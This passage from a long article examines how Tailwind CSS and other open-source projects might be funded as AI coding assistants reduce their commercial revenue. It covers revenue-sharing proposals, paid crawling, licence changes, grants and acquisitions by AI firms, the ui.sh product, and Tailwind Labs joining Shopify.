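According to PPC Land, Preston-Werner suggested that AI companies pay the projects their training data depends on. That would favour projects people had already written a lot about. Koren and colleagues would base payments on current use instead. In what they call a "Spotify for open source", AI platforms would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages the platforms' agents load. The platforms already count package downloads and the text their models process, so the economists expect collecting audited figures to cost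 little and intrude little on users' privacy.

GitHub has done something similar on a small scale. *Thank you to our maintainers* announced $500,000 for more than 900 maintainers of projects GitHub relied on, an average of about $550 each. GitHub could list the packages in its own products, but an AI platform would have to count the packages in everyone else's.

How much each project receives depends on how its use is counted. In a hypothetical example, an AI firm puts $100,000 from one month's subscriptions into a pool, and its agents pick three packages a total of one million times. They never pick a fourth package, a small text parser, but two of the three, an interface library and a chart library, install it automatically.

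| Package (invented) | Times agents picked it | Payment by picks | Payment if automatic installs also count | Payment by picks after one million fake picks of the chart library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS framework | 500,000 | $50,000 | $33,333 | $25,000 |
| Interface library | 300,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Chart library | 200,000 | $20,000 | $13,333 | $60,000 |
| Text parser | 0 | $0 | $33,333 | $0 |

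If only picks count toward payment, the text parser earns nothing, although half of all picks depend on it. If automatic installs count too, it earns as much as the CSS framework, even if it is only twenty lines long and hasn't needed changes for years. Maintainers would then have a reason to split one package into ten. Neither method would count some dependencies. PPC Land notes that Tailwind's developers rewrote the core of version 4 in Rust, but an agent that installs Tailwind does not load Rust as a package.

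The fake picks cost the honest projects half their income. They bring the chart library's owner an extra $40,000, or four cents per fake pick, so cheating is profitable whenever a fake pick costs less than that to produce. The firm could make cheating harder by counting a package once per customer project and ignoring free accounts. Counting by project would also stop automated systems that reinstall Tailwind with every build from inflating its share.

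A count of packages would miss code that an assistant copies or writes from scratch. Developers copy shadcn/ui components into their projects, for instance, where the components look like any other file. With a fixed pool, the AI firm at least has no reason to prefer copying, because it pays $100,000 either way. If it owed a fee for every package loaded, it would save money by steering its agents towards free packages or having them write the code themselves.

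The payments might also be disappointingly small. Suppose Lovable shared 1% of $250 million equally among 50 packages that it uses in every app. Tailwind would get $50,000 a year, less than the price of one Partner sponsorship in January. Koren and colleagues calculated that AI users would have to bring in 84% as much as direct users for developers to keep starting as many projects as before, and the "Spotify" proposal doesn't guarantee that. Whitacre pointed out that musicians are unhappy with what Spotify pays them. He quoted the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubted that any amount would seem good enough "unless it is forced, taxed".

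A bigger obstacle is getting rival firms to act together. A firm that shared its revenue alone would have higher costs than its competitors, whose agents would use the same well-maintained packages for free. Developers who run a downloadable model on their own computers may pay no subscription. The economists say the scheme needs "coordination among AI providers rather than new technology", but coordination may be harder to achieve.

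A couple of years earlier, Whitacre had made a similar proposal that big cloud providers add a line for open source to their customers' invoices, and he had discussed it with some candidate companies. He wrote that those conversations made it "crystal clear" that coordination and will are hard to obtain. AI firms would probably be harder to persuade, because they would be giving up their own revenue, while the cloud providers would only have been passing on their customers' money.

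### Charging crawlers

Paid crawling needs less agreement among AI firms, because each website can set its own price. Eric Holscher made an early case for payment in November 2024, in *AI search should sustain open source, not just index it*. Google indexed open-source documentation for free but sent readers to it, and some projects earned money by showing those readers advertisements. OpenAI had begun signing content deals with large news publishers, and Holscher argued that AI companies should make similar deals to search open-source documentation.

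Few projects are big enough to negotiate a payment deal with an AI company. Buytaert told CMSWire that a site like Reddit could get $60 million from an AI company, but that a smaller publisher needs a middleman. He pointed to Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites and can therefore see which crawlers visit them. Cloudflare would run a marketplace "a little like Google Ads", where site owners set a price and AI companies either pay it or don't crawl the site. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has announced a system of this kind, called pay-per-crawl.

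A per-page fee is a problem for Tailwind because an AI firm may crawl a page once and pay the same fee however many questions its assistant uses the page to answer. If 20 crawlers each read 200 pages of documentation a day at one cent a page (again, invented numbers), the site would earn $40 a day, or about $1,200 a month. Tailwind Labs' revenue was falling by about $15,000 each month.

Coding agents that look up a page while working for a user are a better source of income, because the number of requests rises with use. Tailwind Labs could charge more for these requests. But a model already trained on Tailwind can often manage without the page, and it can read the framework's code, which the MIT licence keeps free. The price therefore could not go very high before AI companies stopped their agents from requesting pages. Assistants would then make more mistakes with new versions, which would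 hurt Tailwind's users.

Buytaert also mentioned putting content behind a free sign-up form. The form would keep out many crawlers and give Tailwind Labs its readers' email addresses, which critics thought the company should already have been collecting. But it would also annoy the people who still read the documentation, who were the only ones likely to buy Tailwind Plus.

### Changing the licence

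Some developers wanted future versions of Tailwind to have a stricter licence. PPC Land discusses the AGPL, an open-source licence under which a company that builds the code into an online service may have to publish the service's source code. Companies that didn't want to do this would have to buy a commercial licence from Tailwind Labs.

The AGPL would put most of the pressure on the wrong people, because when an app builder adds a package to a customer's website, the customer usually runs the site and would have to worry about the licence. An AI company could avoid the problem by telling its assistant to use another framework or the last MIT-licensed version of Tailwind, which anyone could copy and keep maintaining. And if courts decide that AI companies need no permission to train on public code, a new licence would not make them pay for training either.

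A restrictive licence would also make Tailwind less attractive to companies, which choose MIT-licensed software partly because their lawyers do not have to review it. PPC Land expects that such a licence would divide the community and reduce adoption. Sponsors pay for Tailwind because so many people use it, so the project could lose much of that funding if adoption fell.

### Pledges and pooled funds

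Voluntary payments avoid these legal and technical problems. Whitacre calls them "social validation", since companies give partly to earn respect. For example, companies that join the Open Source Pledge pay at least $2,000 a year per developer. Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, employed Whitacre when he wrote about the economists' paper. It raised its open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*.

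Counting developers, which made sense when they were the ones using the packages, works badly for AI companies because their customers cause most of the use. An AI company with 100 developers meets the pledge with $200,000 a year, whether its assistants write code for a thousand people or for millions. If its revenue were $250 million, that would be 0.08% of revenue.

GitHub Sponsors, which lets individuals and companies pay maintainers directly, is probably the best test of how much voluntary funding can provide. It has passed on more than $100 million since 2019 and supports more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations, according to *GitHub Sponsors tops USD $100 million for open source* (Mitchell, 2026). That is roughly $1,400 each over seven years, or $200 a year. Some maintainers live on the money, but the average annual amount is less than two days' pay for one of Tailwind's former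 engineers.

A pooled fund could give fewer projects larger and steadier amounts. Vinogradov, the investor who doubted that Grafana's kind of business would stay safe, chairs the Open Source Endowment, which invests donations and spends the returns, as universities do. This protects projects if donors lose interest, but it requires a lot of money up front. If investments returned 5% a year, paying four engineers at Tailwind's advertised salaries would take about $22 million.

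Governments could contribute too. Whitacre calls Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund the best example of paying for open source through taxes, and Brock told LeadDev she would like each country to combine public, corporate and charitable money in one place. Taxes would solve the problem of rivals who refuse to join in, because AI firms could not opt out.

Somebody would still have to choose which projects to fund. A fund looking for neglected software might reasonably pass over Tailwind Labs, which had dozens of sponsors and had made its founders rich, and instead support a package that one unpaid person maintains. That may be the better use of the money, but it would not have prevented the January layoffs.

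### Grants from AI firms

AI firms have given most of their open-source money to foundations. The Python Software Foundation announced a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic six days after Wathan disclosed the layoffs. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, quotes the foundation's description of a two-year partnership, so they had probably discussed it well before then. The Linux Foundation (2026), the Apache Software Foundation (2026) and the Rust Foundation (2026) announced further funding between March and June.

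| Date in 2026 | Who gave | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Security of Python and its package index |
| 17 March | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Two security programmes at the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million in total | Helping maintainers handle security reports |
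| 7 April | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Infrastructure, security and community |
| 17 June | OpenAI | Rust Foundation | $600,000, including its membership | Rust's development and maintainers |

These four add up to $16.1 million, some of it from companies that earn most of their money outside AI. Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached revenue of $1 billion a year in November 2025, and sharing 1% of that would have produced $10 million a year from one product. Anthropic's separate gifts to Python and Apache total $3 million, and the Linux Foundation did not say how much of the $12.5 million was Anthropic's.

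Much of the money is for a problem that AI made worse. Automated tools now find possible security flaws faster than maintainers can check them, and the March grants pay for help with the backlog. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought maintainers also needed the practical support one of the two programmes could offer. The work is useful, but the grants cover a new cost and do not replace income that a project has lost.

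OpenAI's money for Rust comes closest to what the economists wanted, because part of it will support maintainers of packages that many others depend on. The foundation will decide how to spend the money, and the amount does not depend on what OpenAI's assistants load. As a top-level member, OpenAI also gets a seat on the foundation's board.

None of this was meant for a small company like Tailwind Labs, whose money from AI firms came through sponsorship. A few individual maintainers have received small grants from people who run AI companies. *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025), a page by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, lists 35 grants of $1,000 each from two rounds, in November 2025 and September 2026.

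### Free subscriptions and credits

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic offered maintainers of popular projects six months of Claude Max, its most expensive individual plan. OpenAI answered on 7 March with six months of ChatGPT Pro. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) lists both plans at $200 a month, so each subscription was worth $1,200. daily.dev gives a limit of 10,000 maintainers for Anthropic's offer, so the offer would be worth up to $12 million at list price. It would cost Anthropic less, since many of the maintainers would never have paid for the plan.

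OpenAI also offers credits for using its models, worth up to $25,000 per project, from a $1 million fund it had set up earlier (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Open Source Fund*). If every project received the maximum, the fund would cover 40 projects.

To qualify for Anthropic's offer, a project needed 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main package index for JavaScript. Tailwind CSS far exceeds both thresholds. These criteria come closer to measuring use than those of the other programmes, but a project with 100 million downloads gets the same subscription as one that barely qualifies.

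Free tools help maintainers. Wathan uses AI to add features to Tailwind, and in the economists' model, anything that makes a maintainer's work cheaper lowers the income a project needs. But the tools don't provide a salary, and after six months the maintainers have to pay for them or stop using them. daily.dev describes both offers as a way to get influential developers to use the companies' coding tools, which suggests that the companies also see the offers as marketing.

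### Buying the project

The largest commitments went to projects that the AI firms needed for their own products. In December 2025 Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, a free program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. Claude Code depends on it. Bun had no revenue, though it had 7.2 million downloads a month and enough money to spend another four years looking for a business model (Bun, 2025). Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote that joining Anthropic would spare users the company's search for one.

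On 19 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, whose free tools install packages and check code for Python developers. Astral said the tools were downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month. Its team would join the group that makes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI said it planned to keep supporting the open-source tools. Willison noticed that neither company's announcement mentioned pyx, Astral's package-hosting service, and doubted that the service made sense within OpenAI.

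Buying an open-source project can completely solve its funding problem for as long as the buyer cares about the project, but it also puts one company in charge. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) reviewed Bun six months after Anthropic bought it. Anthropic had kept its promises to leave Bun under the MIT licence, maintain it actively and develop it in public, and downloads were still growing.

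It had also promised that the same team would carry on. RedMonk, a firm that analyses the software industry, could identify about seven employees from before the sale. At least four of them had left or stopped contributing, and another had gone from 745 code changes to one. Outside developers were also contributing much less. AI was writing more than half of the changes in most months, though that had begun before Anthropic took over. RedMonk cautions that people leave projects for many reasons. Still, the open-source licence that protects the code does not ensure that the people who understand it will stay.

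Both buyers chose tools that their coding agents could use directly. Tailwind CSS was useful to AI firms in a different way, because their models wrote it for customers, which didn't require the firms to own it. The Tailwind team found a buyer in September in Shopify, which used the framework itself. *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026), from the web-development podcast Front-End Fire, counted the deal as the latest in a run of companies buying open-source projects for their teams.

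## From sponsorship to joining Shopify

By March 2026 sponsors were covering Tailwind Labs' expenses, but Wathan still wanted to sell a product that customers would buy because it solved a problem. His next attempt was ui.sh, a subscription product that helps AI coding assistants design better interfaces. It was still invite-only in late July. On 9 September he announced that the company was joining Shopify and would take no new customers for ui.sh or Tailwind Plus.

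### A product for people who use AI

On Startups for the Rest of Us, Wathan told Walling that AI had been "our competition ever since it showed up". He disliked competing with AI because he used it every day and it had changed how he worked. He wanted the company to "swim downstream instead of upstream", which meant selling something that gained customers as more developers turned to AI.

Soon after the layoffs, he told Tighten that he had not yet seen a way to build interfaces with AI that felt right. He compared the search for one to walking around a pitch-black cave with his eyes closed, and complained that every two weeks a new model came out that behaved differently.

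At least one customer already used Tailwind Plus to guide AI. On the Tailwind CSS sales page, which still offered the product for a single payment in May, the software founder Derrick Reimer praised its Catalyst kit for letting him "(or my AI agents)" copy how Tailwind's creators structure their components. Wathan sold that kind of guidance directly with ui.sh, which he built with his business partner, the designer Steve Schoger. The two had previously released the design book *Refactoring UI*.

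Sahan's early review, *ui.sh*, describes a set of "skills", which are files of instructions and examples that a coding agent reads before a particular kind of task. A developer ran an installer that connected an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex to a server. When the developer asked for a landing page, for example, the agent fetched rules on typography, colour and layout and followed them as it wrote the code. It could also show the developer several designs side by side to choose from. Wathan promised that nobody would look at the results and think "great, another obviously AI-designed landing page".

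A personal licence cost $120 a year and also covered businesses with less than $250,000 in annual revenue. Larger businesses paid $300 a year for a licence that several people could use. Companies that wanted to build ui.sh into their own products had to negotiate a price. An AI app builder like Lovable could have become a customer this way, although no such deal is known.

Walling had argued that Tailwind Labs should charge every year, and ui.sh did. Paying one engineer at the salary the company advertised in 2024 would have taken roughly 830 to 1,000 of the $300 licences. Tailwind Plus needed about as many sales, but ui.sh renewals would also have helped cover the salary the following year. With personal licences alone, ui.sh would have needed 2,100 to 2,500 sales.

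### "Uncomfortably early"

The first version came out by April 2026. Wathan warned in the launch announcement that the product was "uncomfortably early", and told anyone who wanted a polished version to wait a couple of months. Buyers needed an invitation, which they could get through a Discord community. In late July the ui.sh home page still had a button for requesting an invitation.

Sahan thought the product promising but advised most people to wait. His objections deserve some caution because he sells a competing product, Tailkits UI, and recommended it as an alternative, but some of them came from Wathan's own announcement. The skills produced only one modern style and were meant for new designs, so they were little help to a developer with an existing website. Sahan also expected higher AI bills, since the agent had to read the instructions every time and might produce several designs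 for each request.

His most serious objection was that AI companies tend to build widely known design rules into their models. If a model already spaces pages well, a developer has no reason to pay for instructions on spacing. A customer who bought ui.sh in April later wrote that it had been great "until the models just natively got much better". This is only one customer's experience, but it shows that ui.sh still faced some competition from AI. Tailwind Labs could lose the potential customers it had gained from developers' growing use of AI as the models improved.

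By late July the company had replaced the single command that ran the whole product with nine separate skills. According to ui.sh's *Changelog*, many people "weren't sure what to do with it". The single command also had to work with every AI model, so the team could make little use of abilities that only some models had. One of the new skills designed a page from scratch, and another used an OpenAI image model to suggest a visual style for a new brand. Others added a dark mode to a finished site or adapted a desktop page to phones, which partly answered the complaint about existing websites.

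The new skills ran from files on the customer's computer, so a fault on Tailwind Labs' server could no longer interrupt anyone's work. But the change also brought back the risk that people would download everything and cancel, which Wathan had given as a reason for not selling Tailwind Plus by subscription. When the agent had to fetch its instructions from a server, the company could cut off a customer who stopped paying, but it had less control over files the customer had already installed.

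Tailwind Labs never published the number of subscribers. It sold ui.sh for about five months before closing it to new customers, and apparently never offered it to the general public, so the company had little chance to learn whether the product could support it.

### The announcement

Wathan explained the move in the Tailwind Labs announcement of 9 September. He wanted a stable home where somebody would keep maintaining the framework for the people who depend on it. He also wrote that the company had built "a great little website template business", but that he had always wanted to develop Tailwind "in service of a real product". By that he meant a complicated application whose developers would run into the same problems as Tailwind's users and could improve the framework by solving them.

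Shopify has many such applications. Merchants use its software to design online shops and manage their stock, and shoppers use its checkout and its Shop app. Wathan was also interested in its experiments with "agentic commerce", in which AI agents take part in buying and selling. He added that starting a business had changed his life and that he believed in Shopify's aim of helping more people start one.

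*【Shopify併購】AI掏空開源霸主 賣家官網怎選？* (張, 2026), a column for online sellers in Taiwan, reports that Shopify has used Tailwind internally since 2021. Shopify was also a paying sponsor. In June, Shopify product director Ben Sehl said on the Tailwind Labs partners page that supporting the small team behind the framework was "an easy call". The team joined Shopify about three months later.

Wathan promised that nothing would change for the open-source projects, but he ended the attempt to grow a business around them.

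| Part of the company | What Wathan announced | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind CSS and the other open-source projects | They will always have the MIT licence, and the same team will lead them with Shopify's support | How many people will work on them, and how long Shopify has agreed to pay | 
| Tailwind Plus | Existing customers keep their access, and new ones cannot sign up | Whether anyone will add or update components |
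| ui.sh | The same as for Tailwind Plus | Whether subscribers can renew, and whether they will get new skills |
| Partner programme | Nothing | Who receives the sponsors' money, and what it pays for |

Neither company disclosed the price, Josh Scott of the news site BetaKit reported that day, and no figure had emerged by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Shopify paid a large sum for the company or mainly offered its people jobs. Wathan wrote only that Tailwind was "joining" Shopify, while Scott and others called the deal an acquisition.

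Tailwind Labs can keep its promise of lifetime access to Tailwind Plus without ever adding another component. The code that customers have copied into their websites will continue to work, so they mostly risk losing future updates.

### 110 million installs

Wathan also wrote that the framework is "installed over 110 million times per week", or about 477 million times a month. That is more than six times the 75 million a month that joost.blog gave in January, and would mean installations doubled every three months. Grabanski, in *Supporting Open Source in 2026*, and Hillestad and Melvær also used the January number but described it as downloads.

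Some of this growth is probably real, since AI app builders and automated systems keep installing the framework. But the two numbers may also measure different things. Version 4 of Tailwind has several packages, including separate ones that connect it to different build tools. Wathan did not explain how he counted, but if he added up the downloads of all the packages, one installation would count several times, whereas the January figure may have covered only the main package.

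The three January sources may also have taken their number from the same place, in which case they do not confirm one another. That number could already have been out of date. Wathan's estimate to Tighten, "millions of downloads a day, I think", fits both figures, which come to about 2.5 million and 16 million a day. Installations very likely rose in 2026, but the numbers are too uncertain to conclude that use of Tailwind grew sixfold.

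### Relief, and one company's priorities

Front-End Fire called the deal "good news for everyone", because the team no longer had to worry about money and everybody else could keep using the framework under the same licence. The closing of the paid products supports its view that Shopify mainly wanted the team, since a buyer that wanted the revenue from Tailwind Plus would probably have kept selling it.

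Companies that build on Tailwind had a more practical interest. On the forum of Realmac Software, whose website builder Elements uses the framework, people discussed the news in *Tailwind has been acquired by Shopify*. One was unsure whether "joined" meant Shopify had bought the company, and another thought the announcement raised more questions than it answered. The discussion also included hope that Tailwind would now have long-term support and a reminder that Elements could switch frameworks if a better one appeared.

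張 was more cautious, welcoming the deal as a sign that Shopify would invest in better-looking shops but warning that sellers do not automatically benefit when their platform buys a technology. The benefit depends on where Shopify puts its resources, and 張 expected most to go into developer tools. 張 also advised sellers to check whether their shop designs or add-ons relied on Tailwind Plus or ui.sh, in case their makers stopped updating them.

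The same concern applies to Tailwind's other users. Wathan wants Shopify's needs to shape the framework, which should produce features that he and his colleagues have tested on a large, busy product. But the team could also fix a bug that affects Shopify's checkout before one that affects only a small agency. Tailwind Labs already put its paying sponsors' bugs first, but it had dozens of sponsors with different needs, and the team now has one employer.

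A large owner does not guarantee maintenance either. The abandoned interface framework that Walling described to Wathan in March came from Twitter. If Shopify lost interest in Tailwind, the MIT licence would let anyone copy the code and continue developing it, but somebody would have to pay the people maintaining it. Shopify has a strong reason to keep paying for now because its own products depend on the framework, which Wathan called a "load-bearing" part of the company's technology.

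### The partner programme after September

In June, Tailwind Labs still appealed to companies on its partners page by saying that "Tailwind CSS isn't owned by a big tech company" and that their money directly funded the small team behind the framework. Both arguments became much weaker once the team became part of Shopify. Yet the company kept the programme open and was still using the page to look for partners in late November.

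Sponsors who wanted publicity may see little reason to leave, because Tailwind's website has the same audience of developers and a logo on the homepage is worth as much as it was in August. Sponsors who paid for direct access to the team can also still benefit, as long as Shopify lets the team spend time on other companies' problems.

Companies that sponsored Tailwind as a kind of insurance may now have less reason to keep paying, because Shopify has the means and a reason to keep the maintainers employed. Sanity, for example, chooses each year which projects to support, and might reasonably decide that a project without a wealthy owner needs the money more. No sponsor is known to have stopped because of the deal, and Tailwind Labs has not said whether sponsorship money now goes towards Tailwind or into Shopify's general income.

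### Why sell when sponsors covered the costs?

Wathan's stated reasons for joining Shopify were a stable home for the framework and the chance to develop it inside a large product, and both are believable. He did not mention money trouble in September, and the company could have carried on with about five people if sponsors were still paying as much as in March. The other likely reasons are inferences from what he had said earlier in the year.

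The best-supported explanation is that he did not trust sponsorship to last. He had said as much soon after the layoffs, and although he was more positive by March, the risk remained. Any sponsor that had paid for a full year in January 2026 would have had to decide whether to renew in January 2027, when the layoffs were no longer news. By joining Shopify in September, he avoided depending on those decisions.

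The closure of ui.sh suggests the same conclusion. It was his main attempt to replace the income from Tailwind Plus, and after several months access was still restricted and the design was still changing. He may have decided that it would not earn enough. It is equally possible that Shopify wanted the team's full attention, which is closer to the explanation he gave.

張 concluded more simply that the sponsorships had not been enough to reverse the decline in commercial revenue. This is probably true of product sales, since sponsorships would not make developers buy more components. It does not by itself explain the sale to Shopify, because the company no longer needed product sales to pay its bills. The column also places the 80% fall in revenue within a year, but it took about three years.

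Wathan's personal circumstances may also have mattered. He told Tighten that he had three young children and a fourth on the way, and no energy left to stay up late learning new things. After Tailwind's good years, he didn't need another big success the way he had when he was younger. He found it harder to push through a difficult problem when he could go tobogganing with his children instead, although he also thought life would be less fulfilling if he gave up.

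Wathan had also found it frustrating that helping users could hurt the business, which made it "you against your customers". Shopify earns its money from merchants and does not need developers to visit Tailwind's website. As Shopify employees, he and his team can make the framework easier for AI tools to use without risking their salaries.
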